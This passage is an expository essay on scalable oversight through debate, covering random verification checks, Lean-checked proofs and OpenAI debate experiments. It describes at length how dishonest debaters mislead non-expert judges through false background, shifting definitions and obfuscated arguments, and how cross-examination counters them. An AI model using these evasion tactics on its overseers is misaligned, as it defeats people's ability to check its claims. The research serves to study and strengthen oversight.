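The organiser keeps a running total of evidence, starting at 1, and multiplies it by 1/*p* after each passed check. They accept the schedule once the total reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk they are willing to take of accepting a false claim. For a 5% risk, the total has to reach 20. They reject the schedule if any check fails or if time runs out before the total is high enough.

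Zhang and colleagues prove that the organiser will then accept a false claim with probability at most δ, whatever the AI system does. The reasoning is the same as for a gambler at a fair casino. If the claim is false, each check is like a bet that multiplies the gambler's money by 1/*p* with probability at most *p*, and otherwise loses it all. On average the money does not grow, so a gambler who starts with £1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding £20.

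The other theorem concerns true claims. Let *a* be the lowest chance that an honest AI system answers a question adequately, for example by citing the right record. If the organiser needs *K* passed checks to reach the threshold, and there is time for *K* checks, a true claim is accepted with probability at least (*a* × *c*)^*K*. A larger *K* weakens this guarantee, because each check is another chance for the system or the organiser to make a mistake.

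Suppose a schedule has to meet 10 requirements and breaks one of them. The organiser checks one requirement at random each time and may pick the same one twice. Each check has a 90% chance of missing the broken requirement, so the organiser needs 29 checks to bring the chance of missing it every time below 5% (0.9^29 is about 4.7%). Now suppose the schedule meets all 10 requirements, but the organiser wrongly marks a requirement as broken in 2% of checks. The schedule then has a 0.98^29, or about 56%, chance of passing all 29 checks, so the organiser will reject nearly half of all good schedules.

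This calculation assumes that the list of requirements is complete, that the AI system always cites the right records, and that the organiser's mistakes are independent and never cause them to miss a conflict. In Zhang and colleagues' model, the 2% of checks that go wrong may also accept a bad entry, which raises the number of checks from 29 to 30.

It would be better for the organiser to check the whole list once. If the organiser made mistakes in 2% of checks, they would accept 82% of good schedules and at most 2% of those with a conflict. Repeating each failed comparison before rejecting the schedule would also help, unless the records are so confusing that the organiser makes the same mistake twice. Random checks are more useful when a false claim must be wrong in many places, like Alice's claim about 66 papers, or when the full check is too much work, as with a large matrix product.

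Zhang and colleagues' schedule has 100 requirements. If the organiser carries out 90% of checks correctly, even a review of only random checks needs 332 passes in a row, which a good schedule has almost no chance of achieving. If only one question in five is a random check and the rest follow up on suspicious entries, the review needs 1,663. Follow-up questions may well find a conflict, but the organiser can't count them towards the threshold because nobody knows in advance how likely that is.

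The matrix check does better in their calculations. Their targets are to accept at most 5% of false products and reject at most 10% of true ones. Under their assumptions about human error, five checks meet both targets, while four accept too many false products and six reject too many true ones. Multiplying the matrices in full narrowly misses the first target, because a person is more likely to make a mistake in a long calculation. These assumptions are illustrative, though, and full multiplication would also meet both targets if it were assumed to be slightly easier.

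Nobody has measured how often people make such mistakes in this kind of review. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations without human participants, in which one AI model defended an answer while another questioned it. The simulations had no prescribed checks or threshold, so the results do not test the theorems. When Claude Haiku 4.5 judged Claude Sonnet 4.6 on graduate-level science questions, it accepted 67% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a harder set of questions, it accepted 25% of right answers and 32% of wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the judge may have lacked the knowledge to check the harder claims and challenged only those it partly understood.

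### The Riemann hypothesis

If a computer can check every step of an argument, the judge needs neither random checks nor an opposing expert. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI model Claude. It was about 17 million lines long and written in the language Lean. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that it came with no paper for people to read. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

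Until recently, writing a formal proof took a huge amount of work because every step has to be spelled out. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic's AI took 11 days to produce 13 million lines proving Fermat's Last Theorem. A judge can now reasonably ask an expert for a formal proof in cases where that would once have been impractical.

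The Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge's proof as correct one day after he released it (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). They worked through four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted on his blog, Xena (*…and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026): whether the formal statement means what people think it means, whether the code runs without errors, whether the code proves that exact statement, and whether it exploits a fault in the checker.

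Only a person who understands the statement can answer the first of these questions. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance. It states that *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* never equals *c*^*n* for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* if *n* is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so setting *a*, *b* and *c* to 0 makes the statement false. No correct checker would accept a proof of it. A mistake that made the statement too weak would be more dangerous, because someone could mistake a valid proof of the weaker statement for a proof of the real theorem.

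For the Riemann hypothesis, this part was fairly easy. The formal statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, as a result of a project described in Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), and experts had vetted it carefully. The hypothesis is that every zero of the Riemann zeta function (an input at which the function equals 0) has a real part of ½, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Someone who knows complex numbers and the definition of the function can follow the statement, which takes far less background than following the proof.

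Other statements are much harder to check. A company called Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system could prove it, presumably because most mistakes would have made the statement false. He also found that for about 38 of the 290 papers that OpenAI had released with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the code had passed the checker could easily have assumed so.

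The judge also has to trust the checker. In July 2026, a false disproof of a famous conjecture passed both Lean's own checker and an older version of a separate one. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the disproof exploited two unrelated bugs, which developers have since fixed. A third checker had the same bug as Lean's because its developers had copied that part of the design, so its agreement would have added no evidence that the proof was valid.

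*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes several more checkers that now come with Lean. Claude wrote one of them under close human supervision, together with a proof that it accepts no contradictions if standard set theory has none. Lean's original checker verified that proof, so relying on it still requires some trust in older software. Breitner, who supervised the work, recommends in *Riemann con leche* (2026) running several checkers in the hope that they do not share the same bugs. For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities used checkers written by different people in different programming languages. All of them accepted the proof, so an error now seems extremely unlikely.

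Understanding the proof has taken longer than checking it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes running his own checks in a day, all of which succeeded. He also began a guide for human readers with the help of AI models. Its second draft runs to 265 pages and still relies on thirteen claims that it does not prove, but people can use the theorem without waiting for the guide. By 25 November, Claude and researchers at Anthropic had cut the formal proof to about 76,000 lines, which may make it easier to study.

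### What the judge still needs to know

Even with methods like these, the judge needs some background, mostly about the check rather than the subject. A judge who tests a matrix product has to understand why a wrong product fails at least half of the random checks, or trust someone who does. After learning this, the judge can test any matrix product, whatever the numbers describe.

The claim has to be exact and has to be the one the judge cares about. If the conference records are out of date, a schedule can pass every check and still assign a speaker a slot during their flight. Zhang and colleagues also exclude matters of taste and contested judgments, because their model applies only to claims that are definitely true or false.

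Everyone involved must use words in the same way. Some mathematicians once counted 1 as a prime number. If Alice counted it as prime and Bob did not, their debate about primes would end at whether 1 is prime, and the judge's ruling would settle only which definition to use.

Finally, the judge must be able to carry out the check. According to *AI safety via debate*, a judge can confirm that someone has followed a mechanical procedure correctly even if it involves concepts the judge does not understand. But people often reason with complex concepts in ways nobody knows how to reduce to such a procedure. The toxicologists who disagreed about PCBs could not give the juror a complete list of requirements to sample from, or a known chance that a question about the mice would expose a mistake. Someone would have to explain why the age of the mice and the size of the dose matter before the juror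 could ask a useful question about the mice.

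## Explaining what the judge lacks during the exchange

An expert can wait to explain why the dose matters until the juror needs to know. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell describe two informal attempts at this, both debates about theoretical computer science among people at OpenAI. In each, two people who knew the subject argued before a judge who didn't, and one of the debaters had to lie. The judge believed the liar in the first debate and the honest debater in the second.

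### A misunderstanding that nobody noticed

The first debate was about whether two classes of problems, P and BPP, are probably equal. A problem is in P if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time and always be right. BPP also includes problems for which such an algorithm may flip coins and only has to be right at least two times in three. Running it 101 times and taking the majority answer gives the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. Most experts think the two classes are equal, so the liar presumably had to argue that they differ.

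The debaters could point to a short excerpt from a definition on Wikipedia, but not to any page that answered the question. They wanted to avoid *tells*, signs such as a hesitant voice that might expose a human liar but not an AI system, so they wrote out the debate with very little input from the layperson in the room and later showed the transcript to several other laypeople. Even the layperson who was in the room chose the liar.

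The judge had misunderstood the question. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking, and so never corrected what would have been an easy mistake to fix. Irving and Askell do not say what the mistake was, but the question can be misread in several ways. For example, someone might think it asks whether an algorithm that flips coins is as reliable as one that never makes a mistake. It isn't, so this judge would side with the debater who said that the classes differ. More facts about either class would not help until someone explained that the question is whether every problem that a coin-flipping algorithm can solve quickly also has a quick algorithm, perhaps a very different one, that needs no coins.

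For the second debate, the organisers let the judge comment and ask questions throughout.

### What the judge asked first

The new question was how fast quantum computers can solve Boolean satisfiability. Red, the liar, said they need roughly *N*² steps for a problem with *N* variables. Blue, the honest debater, said nobody has proved an answer, but they very probably need at least 2^(*cN*) steps, where *c* is a constant below 1/2 and probably above 1/10. Each debater could quote one genuine sentence from Wikipedia, but everything else they wrote could be false. The limit was 3,000 words, and neither could take back a move.

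The judge began by asking what nearly every term in the two answers meant. The debaters explained that satisfiability is the task of deciding whether a circuit made of "and", "or" and "not" gates has any setting of its inputs that makes the output true. The judge offered "x or y if not z" as an example with three variables, and the debaters confirmed it. The judge also asked whether the algorithm had to be fast for every circuit or only on average, and learned that it had to be fast for every one.

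To explain the two running times, a debater said that for *N* = 100 the first is 10,000 and the second is too big to write. The judge can learn from this example which answer means "slow", but the claim about the second number is wrong for the values of *c* Blue had given. If *c* is 1/2, the second number is about 1.1 quadrillion, which has only 16 digits. If *c* is 1/10, it is 1,024, which is less than 10,000. The exponential answer does become far larger than the other as *N* grows. Neither debater corrected the example, but the error didn't affect anything they disagreed about.

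The definition of a quantum computer was less helpful. The judge read that it is a computer whose bits have "quantum state" and undergo "quantum operations". The judge asked what a quantum operation was, adding "if it's important", but nobody answered. The debate eventually depended on that piece of background.

### How the dispute narrowed

Blue's opening argument was about a *black box*, a circuit that a computer can test on any input but cannot look inside. An ordinary computer may have to try all 2^*N* inputs. A quantum method called Grover's algorithm needs only about 2^(*N*/2) steps, and there is a proof that no quantum method can do much better. Red replied that another quantum method, Shor's algorithm, solves the problem in *N*² steps. Shor's algorithm is real and famous, but it solves a different problem, factoring whole numbers.

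The judge's questions now cleared up a misunderstanding much like the one that had spoiled the first debate. Blue said that quantum computers can't solve the black-box problem. The judge had thought both sides agreed that they could and disagreed only about how long it would take. A debater explained that "can solve" was short for "can solve in *N*² steps".

The judge also asked Blue why the speed of one algorithm should be strong evidence that no faster one exists. It is a good objection, and the judge needed no computer science to make it. Blue answered that the evidence included the proof about Grover's algorithm.

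The debate could continue with that proof or with Red's supposed algorithm. The judge chose the algorithm, so never had to learn how the proof works. Red described a procedure that starts with every variable at 0 and lets the variables drift slowly towards other settings, while the computer keeps checking that the current setting is either all zeros or a solution. Red said that this constant checking would keep the computer out of every other setting, because repeatedly measuring a quantum system stops it from changing. According to Red, the computer would after a while be equally likely to be at all zeros or at a solution.

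Blue first denied that quantum mechanics contains any such fact, then realised they had overlooked the constant checking and conceded the point. But Blue argued that the effect works against Red. If the only solution is all ones, the computer can't get there by flipping a few variables at a time without passing through settings that are neither all zeros nor a solution. The checking keeps it from entering those settings, so it will stay near all zeros.

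The judge had a similar doubt, reasoning that a single solution among so many settings ought to be extremely hard to find. Red answered that intuitions from classical physics are extremely unreliable here, because a quantum computer in some sense acts on every possible state at once. Blue replied that many such intuitions do fail but that this one was sound. The judge would have expected a stronger answer from someone with a compelling argument. If the computer found the solution by acting on every state at once, the judge asked, why wouldn't the solution appear almost immediately? The judge agreed to move on to specifics but still counted the intuition as evidence against Red.

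Blue then asked what the state would look like halfway through. Red gave figures in which the all-ones state starts out tiny and grows exponentially until it reaches one half after 2*N* steps. Blue could not refute this on the spot. They accepted the figure for the first step and said they would have to work through the calculation to know exactly where Red went wrong. When the judge asked, Blue agreed that the algorithm would work if Red's calculation did, and that this would establish Red's claim. The judge asked to see the calculation, but one of the debaters had never done it and would have needed an adjournment, so they went on without it.

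### Where the judge lost the thread

The argument had reached *amplitudes*, the numbers that quantum mechanics assigns to the possible states of a system. An earlier answer had described an amplitude as roughly a probability. Blue now gave the exact rule, which is that the probability of a state is the square of its amplitude. The judge asked whether they needed to know what the word referred to, and Blue said they could treat amplitudes as "abstract complex numbers". From then on, the judge had only that rule to work with and didn't know what an amplitude was.

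The debaters then argued about diffusion operators, unitary matrices and something Red called "amplitude flow". The judge wrote that a lot of this was "over my head" and suggested that the debaters agree on a piece of evidence that would settle the matter, briefly go through the proof about Grover's algorithm, or find a simple claim to focus on.

Blue had been pressing Red to write down exactly what happens in one step. Red had claimed to have given exact values, but now said that the full matrix was too large to write down. Blue pointed out that exact values for every state would be the matrix, so the two claims could not both be true. Red then gave a short definition of the step. The judge did not know whether mathematicians accept indirect definitions like this one and suggested looking for an example on Wikipedia. A debater, apparently Blue, said that such definitions were fine, and the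 judge accepted this. Since Blue had a strong reason to reject an improper definition, their agreement was good evidence that it was proper.

### The final contradiction

Two facts are enough to check Red's rule. Each state's probability is the square of its amplitude, and the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 1. Blue established the second fact with the one permitted quotation, from Wikipedia's page on unitarity, the property that every quantum operation must have.

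Under Red's rule, each step adds a small fixed fraction of the solution's amplitude to the solution and subtracts the same amount from the all-zeros state. Suppose the solution has amplitude 0.6 and the all-zeros state has 0.8. Their squares are 0.36 and 0.64, which add up to 1, as they should. If the fraction is one tenth, Red's step moves 0.06, leaving amplitudes of 0.66 and 0.74. The squares are now 0.4356 and 0.5476, which add up to 0.9832, so the computer would have a nearly 2% chance of being in no state at all.

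An even quicker check is to start with amplitude 1 on the solution and 0 on the all-zeros state. One step raises the solution's amplitude to 1.1, so the probability of finding the solution would be 121%, which is impossible.

Blue first argued that Red's rule keeps the sum of the amplitudes the same, and that this contradicts keeping the sum of the probabilities the same. Red correctly replied that an operation can do both, as swapping the two amplitudes does. Blue then worked out what Red's rule does to the probabilities, but mistakenly added the small amount to the all-zeros state when Red's rule subtracts it. In the example above, this mistake would give a total of about 1.18 instead of 0.98, so the contradiction holds either way. Neither Red nor the judge mentioned the mistake.

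Red's last defence was that the computer takes a measurement after each step and rescales the amplitudes. Blue answered that the contradiction occurs before the measurement, and that the laws of physics must hold at all times. The debate then reached its word limit. The judge had heard no explanation of how measurement works, but according to the Wikipedia sentence, the probabilities *always* add up to 1.

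The earlier description of an amplitude as roughly a probability could have made Blue lose the debate. If amplitudes were probabilities, Red's rule would be valid, because whatever leaves one state arrives in the other. A judge who remembered only that description would have had no reason to object.

Red also made a mistake that anyone could have caught without knowing quantum mechanics. The figures for the halfway point require the solution's amplitude to roughly double at every step, but under the rule Red gave later, it grows by only a fraction ε/*N* per step, where ε is a small constant. If *N* is 100 and ε is 0.1, a hundred steps increase the amplitude by about 10%, whereas doubling it a hundred times would multiply it by more than 10^30. Neither Blue nor the judge pointed this out.

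The contradiction proves only that Red's algorithm is impossible. Some other quantum algorithm might still be fast, and Blue argued against that with the proof about Grover's algorithm, which the judge had taken on trust. The judge could reasonably infer that a debater with a real algorithm would not have needed an impossible step, but this is evidence about Red's honesty more than about the speed of quantum computers.

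The organisers showed the finished transcript to several other people, in case the first judge had been reading the debaters' faces. All the judges correctly identified the honest debater. Irving and Askell say that the transcripts are examples and shouldn't be taken as real data. The later judges read the first judge's sceptical questions along with the arguments, so their verdicts were not independent. The first judge, though no expert in the field, was also good at working out what would follow from a claim before knowing whether it was true. Red may have been unusually easy to catch, since experts in a field seldom practise building a consistent false story.

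### Why it worked and what it cost

The judge learned very little quantum computing. Nobody explained complex numbers, matrices, Shor's algorithm or the proof about Grover's, and the judge needed none of them to reach a verdict. The debaters explained a term when the judge asked about it or when the argument reached it, and they dropped whole topics once they no longer disagreed about them. A course that prepared someone to judge any debate on this question would have to cover all of this material.

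Some of the reduction in the background a judge needs is visible only in hindsight. Irving and Askell also publish a pruned transcript, which keeps only the exchanges that led to the final contradiction. The judge in this version needs only a few definitions, Red's rule and the sentence from Wikipedia. Nobody could have known during the debate which exchanges would matter, so the real judge also had to follow the discussions of black boxes, Grover's algorithm and watched pots.

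Each debater had a reason to correct explanations that favoured the other side. This helped even when the correction came from Red, who was lying. The definition of a black box overstated the number of steps a quantum computer needs, giving it as 2^*N*. Red gave the correct figure for Grover's algorithm, 2^(*N*/2), in the same reply as the lie about Shor's. Errors that helped neither side, such as the example with *N* = 100, went uncorrected. A mistake that both experts believed would also go uncorrected.

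The experts must also work out what the judge is thinking. The honest debater in the first debate lost because they couldn't. In the second, the judge's questions made this much easier. But a judge will only ask about a gap they have noticed, and people who have misread a question usually think they understand it. It is safer for the judge to say what they think the question means, or to try an example on the debaters, as the second judge did with "x or y if not z". Even a judge who notices a gap may not know whether it matters. The judge who asked about quantum operations left that decision to the debaters, who did not pursue the question.

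A liar can also supply false background. To someone new to the subject, "Shor's algorithm solves this" sounds as plausible as "Grover's algorithm is the best possible". The judge in the second debate never learned what Shor's algorithm does. The lie failed anyway, because Red had to describe the algorithm in enough detail for Blue to attack it. That took most of the debate, though Red had made the claim in one sentence.

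Red's attack on the judge's intuition was more dangerous because it was partly true. Everyday intuitions are often wrong about quantum mechanics, and a judge who knows this may reject a sound one. Blue could defend the intuition, but the judge then had one expert's word against the other's. Asking what Red's claim would imply if it were true helped the judge. Sometimes asking for an explanation isn't enough, and in later debates about physics the debaters could keep redefining some of the terms.

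### Whether the honest answer was true

Blue was honest in that Blue defended what both debaters believed, though nobody had proved it. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* recommends choosing questions on which the debaters or their field agree, and describes this standard as approximate truth, good enough for informative experiments. A judge who sides with the honest debater is therefore agreeing with expert opinion, and would score just as well if the experts were wrong.

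In October 2026, a closely related expert belief turned out to be false. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 1999. It concerns *3-SAT*, a restricted form of satisfiability in which each problem is a list of conditions, and each condition requires at least one of three variables to have a stated value. The hypothesis is that, for some constant *c* above 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, where *n* is the number of variables.

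AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it independently. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a Claude model found the core of its algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Lance Fortnow gives OpenAI's running time in a post on his blog, Computational Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from constants and smaller factors, it is

2^(*n* × log log *n* ÷ √log *n*).

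The exponent divided by *n* is log log *n* ÷ √log *n*. As *n* grows, this ratio falls below every positive constant, so no *c* can satisfy the hypothesis, but it falls very slowly. With base-2 logarithms, it is about 0.66 when *n* is 2^100 and about 0.13 when *n* is 2^10,000.

A quantum computer can run any ordinary algorithm with little loss of speed, so if the debate had been about 3-SAT, Blue's answer would now be false. Red's answer would still be unsupported, and the judges would have correctly identified the liar but believed a false answer from the honest debater.

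The debate, however, was about circuits, and *N* was the number of inputs. The standard method for turning a circuit into a 3-SAT problem gives each gate's output its own variable and adds short conditions that tie it to the gate's inputs, as *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) explains. A circuit with 100 inputs and 10,000 two-input gates becomes a problem with 10,100 variables. Even an algorithm that needed only 2^(*n*/10) steps for *n* variables would take 2^1,010 steps, while trying every input takes 2^100. *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* (Wu and Wang, 2026) applies Anthropic's algorithm to circuits with a wider range of gates, and the exponent there also grows with the number of inputs and gates together.

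The new method therefore brings no gain for circuits that have far more gates than inputs. It eventually beats 2^(*cN*) for every constant *c* when the number of gates is at most a fixed multiple of the number of inputs. The judge had established that the algorithm must be fast for every circuit, so Blue's answer still stands, but without a proof. Brunner and colleagues note that a similar hypothesis remains open for formulas whose conditions can be any length. Such formulas are a kind of circuit, so if that hypothesis is true, ordinary computers cannot do much better than trying every input for circuits in general.

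The refutation still weakens the case for Blue's answer. It does not affect the proof about Grover's algorithm, which covers only computers that cannot look inside the circuit. But Blue also needed the claim that looking inside would not help much, and based it on the majority view among computer scientists. The new algorithms do look inside the problem, and for 3-SAT this helps more than most experts expected. Blue had told the judge that the important question was how much looking inside would help. After Red claimed that Shor's algorithm worked even on black boxes, a debater told the judge that this question no longer mattered, so the least secure part of the honest case went unexamined.

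None of this makes Red's *N*² more plausible. Fast algorithms for all problems of this kind would need a far greater improvement, and OpenAI's result does not come close to it, according to Computational Complexity. The result also has no practical benefit, because OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, as Stefan Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. Blue had also mentioned P versus NP, the question of whether an ordinary computer can solve satisfiability in polynomial time. It was still open when Fortnow discussed it on 4 November 2026 in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland*.

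The expected answer to the first debate, that P and BPP are equal, was also an expert opinion, but nobody has refuted it. P and BPP would be equal if computers could count the solutions of satisfiability problems in polynomial time, so a proof that the classes differ would also prove that computers can't. Nobody knew on 24 November whether they can, as Fortnow noted in *VP ≠ VNP*, a Computational Complexity post about Anthropic's proof of an algebraic version of the claim that they can't.

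## When unfamiliar terms cannot be pinned down

In the debate about quantum computers, the judge could catch Red because Red eventually wrote down an exact rule. Later in 2019, Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI on physics debates in which the dishonest debater could often avoid being exact.

Barnes and colleagues took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require careful understanding but little calculation. They wanted questions that attentive judges often got wrong and debaters reliably got right, with no simple, decisive argument for the answer. They were fairly confident that debate would work for formal mathematics and wanted to study less formal reasoning.

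At first, the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters. Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, judged the transcripts. The workers rushed, so the researchers switched to better judges who could question the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The researchers then set a target: judges should reach the correct verdict more than 90% of the time, taking at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. They wanted honesty to have an advantage that anyone taking part could see, which would also be quicker to measure than a small statistical one.

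In one exchange about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater avoided answering by pretending not to understand what "varying" meant and asking another question. Judges found it hard to keep track of which questions were still open. Dishonest debaters also did well when they could choose how to divide up the problem, because a misleading framework can lead to a wrong answer even when each claim made within it is true.

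### Fixed rounds

The researchers replaced free discussion with fixed rounds. Both debaters write at the same time, so neither gains by going first or last. Each supports their position with two to four claims in at most 250 characters, then has another 250 to object to the other's claims. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the only subject of the next round, and this repeats until the debaters reach a set limit or have nothing left to challenge. The judge's ruling on the last round decides the debate.

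The organisers tell the judge that exactly one debater is trying to be as helpful as possible and make true claims. A judge who finds good evidence of a lie can therefore rule against the liar without weighing two long cases.

Alice and Bob's dispute about prime numbers narrowed in much the same way. But the meaning of the physicists' terms changed between rounds, while "from 8 to 15" meant the same thing throughout.

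### The iceberg's displacement

Suppose an iceberg floats in a tub full to the brim. It contains 900 kg of ice, which takes up about 1,000 litres, and a 200-litre air bubble below the waterline. Like the ice cube, the iceberg displaces its own weight of water, so 900 litres of it are under water, made up of 700 litres of ice and 200 of air. If the air escapes and water fills the hole, the ice sinks until 900 litres of ice are under water, and the water level doesn't change.

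The dishonest debater argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "displacement" means the volume of ice under water, it does increase, from 700 litres to 900, but the water doesn't spill because the extra ice only replaces the lost air. If "displacement" means the volume of ice and air together, an increase would make the water spill, but the total stays at 900 litres. The debater has to use the first meaning in the premise and the second in the conclusion.

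Under the rules, the honest debater has to pick one step to attack. If they attack the premise, the dishonest debater can claim to have meant only the ice. If they attack the inference, the dishonest debater can claim to have meant the ice and the air. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a safer one when challenged.

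If a term has only two possible meanings, the honest debater can ask which one applies, but the answer may need clarifying too. "The displacement due to the iceberg" could mean the space the ice takes up under water, or the water that its weight pushes aside. A debater who chooses weight may mean mass times gravity, or the force with which the iceberg presses down, which is slightly smaller because the surrounding air buoys it up. "The iceberg" may or may not include the bubble. Each definition uses up characters and adds more words that the debaters could dispute.

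The honest debater can instead explain the trick by saying that the other side earlier needed the total displaced water to increase but is now defending only an increase for the ice. Barnes and colleagues' wording of this point takes about 220 of the 250 characters, and the judge has to remember the earlier round to follow it. In practice, such explanations didn't work reliably. The judge can't rule against anyone who is ambiguous either, because the honest debater can't avoid ambiguity. Displacement is a fairly easy concept, and the researchers expected more trouble with less familiar ones.

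The judge in the quantum debate could fill many gaps in their knowledge by asking what a word meant, but here a judge could know every definition of "displacement" and still not know which one a debater was using at a given step.

### Questioning a saved copy

The researchers' remedy was *cross-examination*. When a debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of the debater at that moment, which is possible if the debater is an AI system. The opponent can question the copy later and show its answers to the judge. The copy has no information about what happened after it was saved. The judge spends time on the questioning only if a debater quotes from it.

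In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks a saved copy of the dishonest debater whether "displacement" covers the ice and air under water or only the ice. The copy can't pick the more convenient meaning because it doesn't know which step the honest debater will attack. The honest debater attacks the inference if the copy says "only the ice" and the premise if it says "ice and air". If the copy refuses to choose, the honest debater can rephrase the question and, if that fails, show the judge the refusals. The dishonest debater should then be unable to rely on a claim they would not commit to.

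The dishonest debater could also answer at random. If each copy is equally likely to give either meaning, ten copies will all agree only 1 time in 512, so the honest debater will almost certainly have a contradiction to show.

The rules let a debater ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to quote. This could also hurt an honest debater. If each copy of the honest debater had a 5% chance of answering carelessly, the chance of at least one careless answer in ten would be 40%. Showing the judge all ten would reveal that the mistake was unusual, but the judge would have more to read.

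People can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues suggested using teams of two instead. Suppose Ann suspects that Ben has changed what he meant by a word in round 2. Ben's partner, who has been out of the room, reads the debate only up to round 2 and answers the same question as Ben. Ann's partner then sees both answers and guesses which came from Ben's partner. If the guess is correct, Ann's team wins the debate. The researchers hadn't tested this method when they described it. A reader pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, so a team should demand the test whenever it thinks its chance of winning has fallen below 50%, even if it doesn't suspect a change in meaning.

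Barnes told Daniel Filan in a 2021 interview that saved copies had made the researchers' approach feel much more promising. The evidence from practice is thin, though. Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination seemed promising in several examples but give no success rate.

### A computation too large to describe

Barnes and colleagues also describe the ambiguity problem as a dispute about a computer. The computer runs for 2^*n* steps, and its memory holds far more than the judge could read. The dishonest debater makes a false claim about what the memory contains when the run ends.

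If the memory were small, the debaters could settle this by repeated halving, as with the prime numbers, because the dishonest debater could write down the memory's exact contents at each halfway point. For *n* = 100, the run has more than 10^30 steps, but 100 halvings would reduce the dispute to a single step, which the judge could check.

When the memory is large, the dishonest debater can give only a short description of the halfway point, and many different memory contents fit it. In the next round, the descriptions on both sides of the disputed step may be equally vague. The dishonest debater can then interpret them one way to defend the first half and another way to defend the second, as with the iceberg's displacement. The honest debater can't find out which half is wrong by asking any practical number of questions.

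Cross-examination solves this in theory. The honest debater can ask copies saved at the start of the debate about any single bit of memory at any step. The answers that most copies would give for each bit together describe the whole run, even though nobody has written it down. Since the claimed ending is false, this description must contain a mistake, and the honest debater can steer the halving towards it. If the dishonest debater sticks to what the copies would say at the end of the halving, the judge sees an impossible step. If they change a bit, the honest debater asks several copies about that bit and shows the judge the contradiction.

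This extends debate from PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, to NEXP. A problem is in NEXP if every "yes" answer has a solution that a computer can check in exponential time, and the solution itself may be exponentially long. An example is whether a few types of tile can cover a square floor, given rules about which types may lie next to each other. If the floor is 2^100 tiles wide, nobody could write down the whole arrangement, but naming one position takes only 200 bits.

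If an expert claims to have such an arrangement, an opponent can ask one copy of the expert about a tile and another copy about the tile next to it. If the copies describe the same faulty arrangement, two neighboring tiles somewhere will break the rules, and the opponent can ask about those. If the copies don't stick to one arrangement, the opponent can ask both about the same tile and get different answers. Police use the same idea when they question suspects in separate rooms. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved in 1990 that a judge can check any claim in NEXP by questioning two experts who cannot communicate.

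Computer scientists generally believe that NEXP is larger than PSPACE, though this had not been proved when the researchers wrote. Like the PSPACE result, this one assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, because the opponent has to know where an arrangement of more than 10^60 tiles goes wrong. Barnes and Christiano (2020) write in *Debate update* that if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of work, the judge can trust only conclusions in a much smaller class, MA. These are claims for which an expert can write out a complete proof that the judge can check in polynomial time with the help of coin flips. A dishonest debater can exploit an opponent's limits with an obfuscated argument, which has a flaw that neither debater can find.

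The honest debater also has to know what the other side's copies would say. Barnes and colleagues justify this assumption by making both debaters copies of the same system. A reader objected that identical systems might still spend their effort on different things, and one reply suggested having both debaters share a single model's internal calculations. Using copies also creates a problem, because a dishonest debater wants to be unpredictable to its opponent while giving the same answers as its own copies, and the opponent is a copy too. The researchers compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players, where teammates must make the same move but cannot secretly agree on it. They think the game has no equilibrium (no stable pair of strategies), so training might produce strange behaviour.

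Later papers also use "cross-examination" for procedures without saved copies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use it for the method in which Bob points to one faulty step in Alice's written calculation. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses a procedure in which one expert estimates the probability of each successive bit of a computation's record, and the other can stop at any estimate and ask for a ruling on it. Both procedures need claims that are already exact, so neither helps the judge work out what someone meant by "displacement". *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes all existing debate protocols as insufficient in some way and lists adding cross-examination to a newer protocol as an open problem.

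### When the parties share no language

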